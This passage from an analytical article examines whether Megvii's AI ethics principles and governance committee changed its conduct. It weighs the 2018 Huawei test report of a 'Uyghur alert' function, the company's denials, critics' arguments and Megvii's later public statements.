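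The role of the American measures in the Shanghai delay is hard to establish. The exchange had approved Megvii almost two years after the blacklisting, so it did not regard the Entity List as disqualifying. SenseTime, which was on both American lists, listed in Hong Kong at the end of December 2021. Heavy losses and the regulators' doubts about related companies are at least as plausible explanations, but the regulator's own reason is not known.

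### Megvii in 2026

The three founders have largely moved on from Megvii. In January 2025 they pledged all their Megvii shares to a Chongqing industrial investment fund, according to the TMTPost commentary on Megvii. Yin Qi chairs Qianli Technology, formerly Lifan, and since January 2026 has also chaired StepFun, which develops large AI models. Tang Wenbin runs the robotics company Dexmal, which in June 2026 took over the logistics robot business Megvii had spun off two years earlier.

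Megvii was still operating, despite the commentary's headline that it was gone. Five days later, 环球网's *旷视科技董事长兼CEO赵康：TMF决定物理世界AI场景的纵深* (2026) reported a conference speech by Zhao Kang, Megvii's chairman and chief executive. Zhao promoted AI agents that monitor dangerous jobs, such as work at height, check them against safety rules and raise the alarm. In September, ITBear's *旷视15年技术沉淀* (2026) marked the company's fifteenth year and covered the same line of products. Both articles are promotional, so they are better evidence that Megvii was still selling than of how well it was doing.

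Zhao also described a partnership with Hygon, a Chinese chipmaker. He cited performance, compatibility with Nvidia's software and secure domestic supply as reasons for choosing its processors. Megvii was adapting its models to Chinese chips seven years after Yin Qi told staff that the company would have to rebuild its supply chain.

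## Whether the ethics measures were substantive or reputational

Ethics washing means publishing ethical commitments to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. A self-interested motive does not prove ethics washing, because a company can adopt a rule to please investors and still follow it. Megvii's critics have written mostly about its motives. There is much less evidence about its conduct, and the most important piece dates from before the Principles.

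### Megvii's defence

In his letter to investors in the draft prospectus, Yin Qi called the measures "real policies, not mere words". He wrote that the ethical problems facing AI scientists were "not unique to China or to Megvii", as Quartz reported, and that a pioneer of the industry had a responsibility to make sure its technology did good. Dai quotes another aim from the letter, to find "solutions that respect people's dignity and privacy". Neither passage gives an example of a decision that the policies had changed, but the policies were so new in August 2019 that there may not have been one.

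Megvii kept promoting its ethics measures after the United States blacklisted it. In December 2019 its president, Fu Yingbo, spoke at a business summit in Chengdu that the leaders of China, Japan and South Korea also attended. Fu acknowledged that AI had brought problems such as threats to privacy. In its release about the event, Megvii (2019) wrote that it had "a robust system to ensure the implementation of these principles", including the AI Ethics Committee. Megvii was still trying to list in Hong Kong, so the summit does not show that its interest in ethics would continue once it no longer needed investors.

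Megvii also claimed to have acted early. Tencent had issued more detailed AI principles in 2018, according to MERICS, so Megvii was not the first Chinese technology company to publish them. Yin Qi's claim to have set up the first governance committee, in July 2019, is stronger. Megvii's rival SenseTime says it was among the first in the industry to form such a committee, but *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022), SenseTime's report on its ethics work, dates the committee to January 2020. Megvii was about six months ahead if its own date is right. If its committee assembled only in late 2019, as Emmanuel Lagarrigue's account suggests, the lead was much shorter.

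A timeline by MERICS (2023) lists Megvii's Principles among the "seminal developments" in Chinese AI ethics since 2017, alongside the national principles. Their inclusion reflects a judgment about their place in the Chinese debate and is not evidence of whether Megvii followed them.

The record of Megvii's investors gives this defence less support. Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021), a study of 53 large venture capital firms and start-up accelerators, cited Sinovation Ventures and Qiming Venture Partners as examples of investors in a company linked to surveillance in Xinjiang. Its evidence on Megvii came from a 2019 BuzzFeed News article and the US blacklisting, so it added nothing new about the company. It also criticized Sinovation's public policy on environmental, social and governance risks for not specifying how far the firm considered human rights.

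Sinovation replied that its website carried only a summary of its policy, and that its checks on companies could include site visits and outside experts. It wrote that it had invested in Megvii in 2013 because the company was a leader in computer vision, and that "we believe that technology is neutral". The published extract, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from Sinovation Ventures to Risky Business report*, does not mention the Principles or the committee. Megvii had not yet launched City IoT in 2013. But Amnesty dates Sinovation's investment to 2016, so the firm may have invested twice, the second time after Megvii had begun selling to the police.

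Sinovation's argument that technology is neutral defends the investment but is hard to reconcile with the ethics measures. If technology is neutral, a developer has little reason to restrict what it builds. Megvii had told investors that it structured its products to guard against misuse, which assumes that design can affect misuse.

### The timing

In August 2019, Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, called the timing of Megvii's ethics measures opportunistic. He also noted that the draft prospectus never mentions Xinjiang, and argued that Megvii was using one retraction by Human Rights Watch to avoid other questions about its work.

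The order of events supports the first criticism. Megvii published the Principles after the first reports of a possible blacklisting, and described the committee in a document meant to sell shares. Caixin Global reported that earlier in 2019 Megvii had reconsidered listing, partly because international investors had doubts about China's use of facial recognition. It therefore had those investors to reassure. Fortune (2019) reported that Megvii was setting up the committee because it was concerned about its reputation, and Quartz wrote that Yin Qi's letter appeared to address the concerns about Xinjiang and US sanctions.

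But companies often write down their policies when they prepare to list, whether or not they are sincere. Chinese policy also gave Megvii a reason to act, separate from any pressure from Washington or investors. In July 2019, the month Megvii published the Principles, China's central leadership issued a plan for a national committee on the ethics of science and technology. SenseTime cites this policy as a reason for creating its own committee. A Megvii executive sat on the science ministry's AI governance committee, so the company was well placed to know what officials wanted. Pleasing a regulator would still be a reputational motive, as in Ding's explanation, but the threat from the United States need not have been the only cause.

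Ding identified a real gap on Xinjiang. Megvii later disclosed that it had earned a small share of its 2018 revenue there. Investors had good reason to want to know about Megvii's business there, because the threat of sanctions arose from surveillance in the region. The prospectus did discuss surveillance in general terms. According to BloombergQuint's *Alibaba-Backed Startup Tests Investors’ Appetite for AI Security in Hong Kong*, Megvii acknowledged possible concern about the misuse of AI for mass surveillance, which "could affect user perception, public opinions and their adoption".

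Megvii could hardly have discussed repression in Xinjiang in a public filing without antagonizing the Chinese government, its main customer, so the omission reveals little about what its managers privately thought. It does suggest that they had little room to act, because a company that cannot name a problem in public would also find it difficult to publish a rule against it.

The third criticism seems stronger in hindsight, because Megvii cited the Human Rights Watch correction again in October 2019 to dispute the blacklisting. Megvii was entitled to point out that a serious accusation had been wrong, but the correction did not resolve the other questions.

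### Rules without enforcement

*Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019), a GISWatch chapter from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, compares the use of facial recognition against Uyghurs with two Chinese texts that call for fairness, a draft pledge by an AI industry alliance and the national principles. It concludes that the surveillance does not seem to comply with either. Neither text is enforceable, and even the constitution's guarantee of equality among ethnic groups cannot be enforced in court unless civil laws also provide for it. The chapter argues that the gap between statements and practice shows the weakness of unenforceable ethics and suggests that ethics washing is not confined to the West.

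The GISWatch chapter does not mention Megvii's Principles. It names Megvii among the companies reported to be supplying surveillance operations in Xinjiang, but it cites an earlier issue of Ding's newsletter for this, so GISWatch and Ding are not independent sources on this point.

Its argument applies fairly well to the Principles as Megvii published them in July 2019, because no outsider could enforce them. It applies less well to the August measures, because a committee with outside members, a whistleblowing procedure and a covenant for customers are at least attempts at enforcement, though the company controlled all of them. The argument also does not show that Megvii broke its promises, since a company can keep a promise that nobody can enforce. GISWatch also saw a use for unenforceable principles, urging campaigners to judge Chinese companies against them and expose any mismatch.

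MERICS explains in more detail why a company might follow some of its principles and neglect others. Companies want to avoid a backlash from regulators and the public, which is a real risk in China. More than 70% of respondents to a 2019 survey were worried about privacy violations as facial recognition spread, and a visitor to a Hangzhou wildlife park sued over its face scans and won. But companies are also reluctant to adopt safeguards that take time and money. The government supports AI companies through its policies and is often a major client, so they have political, financial and reputational reasons to build what its security agencies want. They also have limited ability to refuse.

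These incentives would tend to make a company take more care over products whose users can complain or sue than over products for the police. City IoT was the larger business for Megvii.

MERICS credits Chinese companies' AI ethics principles and research with "good-faith intentions" but finds that most lack concrete measures to put them into practice. Megvii was a partial exception because it had created a committee, though MERICS could not tell what changes the committee had brought about, "if any". The study covered the whole Chinese AI sector and did not examine Megvii's contracts or internal decisions, so it can explain why Megvii might have been tempted to neglect its principles but cannot show whether it did.

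### The Uyghur alert test

In December 2020 IPVM, working with the Washington Post, published a Huawei report dated 8 January 2018 on a test of whether Megvii's facial recognition software worked with Huawei's video system. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and cloud platform, and Megvii supplied the recognition software. The report was marked confidential, but IPVM found it on Huawei's public European website. Huawei deleted it shortly after IPVM asked for comment.

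The report lists dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's system that Huawei had verified. Megvii's software passed the test for one of these, the "Uyghur alert", and a separate test of whether it could determine "ethnicity" as part of its analysis of facial attributes.

The second result is harder for Megvii to explain because attribute analysis does not need a database of known people. If the report is accurate, Megvii's software could sort people by ethnicity even if they were not in a database. An alert, by contrast, could conceivably rely on the database matching that the company had described in 2019.

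Huawei did not dispute that the report was genuine. It told IPVM that this was "simply a test" that had "not seen real-world application", and that it supplied only general-purpose products and no custom algorithms. IPVM asked how Huawei could know that nobody had used the system, but reported no answer. A week later Huawei added that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating.

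Megvii again denied designing or customizing its products to target or label ethnic groups, and said its business was about the safety and well-being of individuals. The company would not discuss the document on the record.

Neither reply explains who made the function. Huawei said it provided no custom algorithms, and Megvii said it did not design products to label ethnic groups, yet the report records that the system did label them. The function most likely came from Megvii, which had supplied the recognition software. Huawei may have set the list of tests and Megvii may have met it with a general tool for classifying faces, but that tool could still classify people as Uyghur. Megvii's reply was in the present tense, so it could have been true in December 2020 if the company had removed the function since the test, but Megvii did not claim to have done so.

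China's foreign ministry called the findings "purely slander" and said facial recognition in China did not target any ethnic group. The US State Department later cited the media coverage in its annual human rights report, but neither response added evidence about the software.

The report does not identify a customer or a place where anyone installed the system. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii facial recognition product and mentioned a completed joint test, but IPVM could not establish that this was the same product or that it included the alert.

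The test took place eighteen months before the Principles, so it cannot show that Megvii broke them. It does show that Megvii already had software that could pick out Uyghurs when it promised fairness and respect for human rights. That software was an obvious candidate for review. The committee may have reviewed it and had it withdrawn. But in December 2020 Megvii had a strong incentive to announce such a change, and it gave a general denial instead. This is modest evidence that the ethics measures had not led it to drop the function, though company lawyers may have advised against saying anything that confirmed the report.

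### What the committee and the institute produced

On 8 January 2020, Megvii announced an AI governance research institute, exactly six months after the Principles and two days after Reuters reported that the Hong Kong exchange had cleared the share sale. According to the company text carried by Finet (2020), the institute would study problems common to AI governance worldwide and discuss them with experts and the public. Its first publication was a list of ten controversial AI incidents, including fatal crashes of self-driving cars, a smart speaker that told its owner to stab herself, and a face-swapping app.

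None of the ten entries is about Xinjiang or Chinese police use of facial recognition. One does cover California legislators' ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, and it reports critics' fears about civil liberties and wrongful arrests. Another is about a Stanford University study in which software guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs. The institute quoted a psychologist who warned that judging people by their appearance would be disastrous, and it noted the danger in countries where homosexuality is illegal.

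The same objections apply to software that classifies faces as Uyghur for the police. Megvii's researchers evidently understood the danger of inferring a sensitive characteristic from a face, at least in a foreign example. They also included two disputes in China that reflected badly on the industry, the Hangzhou wildlife park case and one over headbands said to measure schoolchildren's concentration. But these disputes involved businesses and a school, not the security services.

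Yin Qi's speech in July 2020 had a similar emphasis. He said that when Megvii began using facial recognition in finance, there were no standards or laws to follow, so it had to develop the technology and govern it at the same time (Xinmin Weekly, 2020). In his view, the most important problem now was who holds the rights to facial data. He said this affected product design and the signing of contracts, and that Megvii had done "a lot of work" on it.

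This is the most specific account Yin Qi is known to have given of Megvii's governance work. It suggests that the company was doing something practical about facial data, though he named no product or contract that had changed. It also fits the incentives MERICS described, because disputes over facial data could lead consumers to sue. The magazine's report of the speech does not mention police customers. Yin's warning that unresolved conflicts with ethics and law were "time bombs" appealed to self-interest, but it may still have been sincere. A company that fears ruin has good reason to make its controls work, at least against the dangers it takes seriously.

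Megvii's later public pages are vaguer. Megvii's *Leader and Practitioner in AI*, a company profile still online in June 2026, describes the committee and the institute as dealing with AI governance and "the regulation of Megvii's own conduct". It names no members and gives no example of a case they considered. Its list of milestones stops in 2022, so the text may be old, and its present tense is poor evidence that the committee still meets. The company's "Responsible AI" page has only a paragraph of general aims.

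Neither these pages nor the press accounts of the committee identify a decision it made, a contract Megvii refused or a product it changed on ethical grounds. The lack of reported refusals is weak evidence that Megvii refused no contracts. A company that sells to the police would be unwise to publicize turning them away, and its customers might insist on confidentiality. An ethics committee can also persuade a sales team to drop an idea before there is a contract to refuse.

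Megvii's silence about the committee's procedures and products is more telling, because it could have described these without naming a customer. SenseTime, which also sold surveillance technology and was on the same US blacklist, published a report in 2022 on how it had organized and practised ethics governance. It was still promoting this work in *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (2025), a brochure with a foreword signed by Zhang Wang, the chair of SenseTime's ethics committee. These publications show that a Chinese facial recognition company could say more about its committee than Megvii does on its website, although they are also good publicity and do not prove that SenseTime turned down harmful work.

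Announcements of product changes need checking too. GISWatch cites a report that in 2018 the camera maker Hikvision phased out an option to identify minorities, but in December 2020 IPVM still listed Hikvision among the companies offering software to detect Uyghurs.

The prospect of a listing did not always create pressure to show results, either. At Megvii's hearing on 9 September 2021, the STAR Market's listing committee asked two questions, one about the company's competitiveness, given its unstable customer base, and one about protection for domestic investors (Shanghai Stock Exchange, *科创板上市委2021年第66次审议会议结果公告*, 2021). Neither concerned ethics, and the committee approved the application without asking for further work.

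Showing inaction would require more specific evidence than a lack of publicity, such as a contract for a Uyghur alert that Megvii signed after July 2019, or testimony from an employee whose complaint the committee ignored. Ding, GISWatch, MERICS and IPVM produced neither.
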